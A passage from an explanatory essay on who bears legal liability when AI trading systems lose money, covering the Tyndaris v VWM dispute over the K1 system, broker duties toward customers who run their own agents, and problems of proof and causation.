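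The worst loss came on 14 February 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), which draws on court filings. K1 predicted a rise that morning and ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. Prices fell after high inflation figures, and a stop-loss closed the position after a 1.4% drop, though the index recovered within hours. The account lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's own money.

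VWM stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses of about $22 million, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The two sides disagreed about basic facts:

| Question | Li's account | Tyndaris's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the stop-loss? | K1 would set it each day, based on factors such as volatility | People would set it |
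| When would K1 trade? | At the best moments during the day | Once in the morning at first, with more signals to follow later |
| What did Tyndaris promise? | It exaggerated K1's abilities | It never guaranteed a profit |

In yet another description, the founder of 42.cx said that K1 only supplied signals about market sentiment, and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. If so, the stop-loss behind most of the loss was a human decision, and the "AI-run" account was less autonomous than its client believed.

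The case shows what a client can claim without knowing why a system made a trade. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), based on the parties' legal submissions, lists the main issues as how K1 worked, what Tyndaris had said about it, what testing Tyndaris had done, whether Tyndaris had enough expertise and had acted as a prudent professional manager, and how much human intervention was appropriate. A court could decide all of these from marketing material, test records and the instructions given to the broker, without establishing why K1 predicted that prices would rise on 14 February.

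The claim about supervision had a weakness because VWM had wanted an account that traded without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. A client that asks for this has little reason to complain that nobody overruled individual trades, but it can still expect the manager to set sensible limits before trading starts and to stop the system if it malfunctions.

The stop-loss also shows how hard it is to prove what caused a loss. A wider stop might have kept the position open until prices recovered, but it would have cost more if they had kept falling. VWM would have had to show which stop a competent manager, or the system it thought it was buying, would have used that day.

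The case settled in May 2020, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so the court never ruled on these questions and set no precedent. The case is still a useful guide to what clients should ask for in writing: which decisions the system makes, which ones people make, what tests the manager has run, and who can stop the trading.

### Investors who run their own agents

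A person who connects an agent to a brokerage account chooses the agent, the prompt and the amount of money, so they are in effect both operator and client and have no manager to sue. At Robinhood, for example, the customer bears all the risk of an outside agent's orders.

In the US, a broker must act in a customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy. If the customer's own agent chooses the trades, the broker generally hasn't recommended anything. The broker must still check orders against its limits and handle them properly. If a customer disconnects an agent and the broker keeps accepting its orders, the customer would have a reasonable complaint.

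Responsibility is less clear when the broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood has done since September. A customer could argue that the agent's suggestions are the broker's recommendations. An outside developer that sells personalised advice about securities may have to register as an investment adviser, and would then owe its customers a fiduciary duty. A company that sells access to a general-purpose language model can argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice.

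The EU rules are also unclear for individuals. If a private client has direct electronic access, the broker alone is responsible for compliance. But an ordinary brokerage app usually does not count as direct access, because the customer does not control exactly when an order reaches the exchange. ESMA's guidance on orders from someone else's algorithm gives an example involving two firms, so it is unclear how far the guidance applies to an agent a customer built at home.

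General liability law offers investors little help. English law makes producers liable without fault for some defective products, but Enyo Law notes that this liability covers death, injury and damage to private property, and applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. It therefore does not cover trading losses. An investor would have to prove that a developer was careless or made a false statement, and the sums are usually too small to justify a lawsuit.

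An individual can also owe money or penalties to others. Bans on market manipulation apply to private investors too, and an agent trading on margin can lose more than the customer deposited. Avanza's clients in Sweden have a licensed firm that owes them duties, but only if they can invest a million kronor, so people with less to invest have less protection.

### Whether existing duties are enough

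The UK taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. Its reasoning fits trading systems well in one respect, because the main duties cover what people do before and during trading. Even if nobody can describe the strategy, a court can ask whether a manager tested the agent, limited its borrowing and reacted to warnings.

A manager can be liable for a trade without having foreseen that particular trade. Enyo Law explains that developers and deployers are liable for their systems' autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted that DX Terminal Pro's agents would crowd into the token FEET, but it was much easier to predict that agents with the same model and data might crowd into the same asset.

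The opposing view is that many duties assume someone knows the strategy. In the Singapore case B2C2 v Quoine, for example, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and the seller must have known it. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the judge looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote the relevant part. Simmons & Simmons point out that this worked because the program was "largely deterministic". If a system writes its own rules, the programmer's knowledge may reveal little about the trade in dispute.

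*When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) raises a similar problem for false statements. The traditional law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency, which autonomous systems call into question. This matters if an AI agent wrongly tells a client that a strategy never borrows money, but less in a case like Tyndaris, where people made the promises.

The more serious difficulty is proof, because a client usually has to show that the loss would not have happened if the manager had been careful. With a fixed program, an expert can add the missing limit or correct the error, rerun it on the same day's data and compare the results. With an agent that decides each trade from a prompt, this comparison may be worthless. In the bitcoin experiment, returns varied widely between runs with identical inputs. If the agent lost 15% and a rerun with better instructions loses 5%, the difference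 could be chance. Many reruns would give a range of results, but only if the provider still offers the same version of the model.

One remedy would be to shift the burden of proof. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, in some AI cases, that a defendant's fault caused the harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. A narrower presumption for trading could apply only if the firm failed to keep the model version, prompts and logs needed to investigate a loss.

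Making operators pay for every loss, whether or not they were careless, would go too far. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about one year in six, so operators would in effect be insuring their clients against ordinary bad luck.

For professional firms, the case for existing duties is the stronger one. A manager that can't describe its agent's strategy can still describe the limits on it, for instance that the agent trades only 500 named shares, never borrows, and stops after the account falls 15% from its peak. A client can check these limits against the record of orders, and a regulator can ask why the firm chose them. A firm that can't state even such limits has no reasonable basis for trading with a client's money. This argument doesn't extend to individuals who use their own agents, because most of these duties fall on a professional operator, which those individuals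 don't have.
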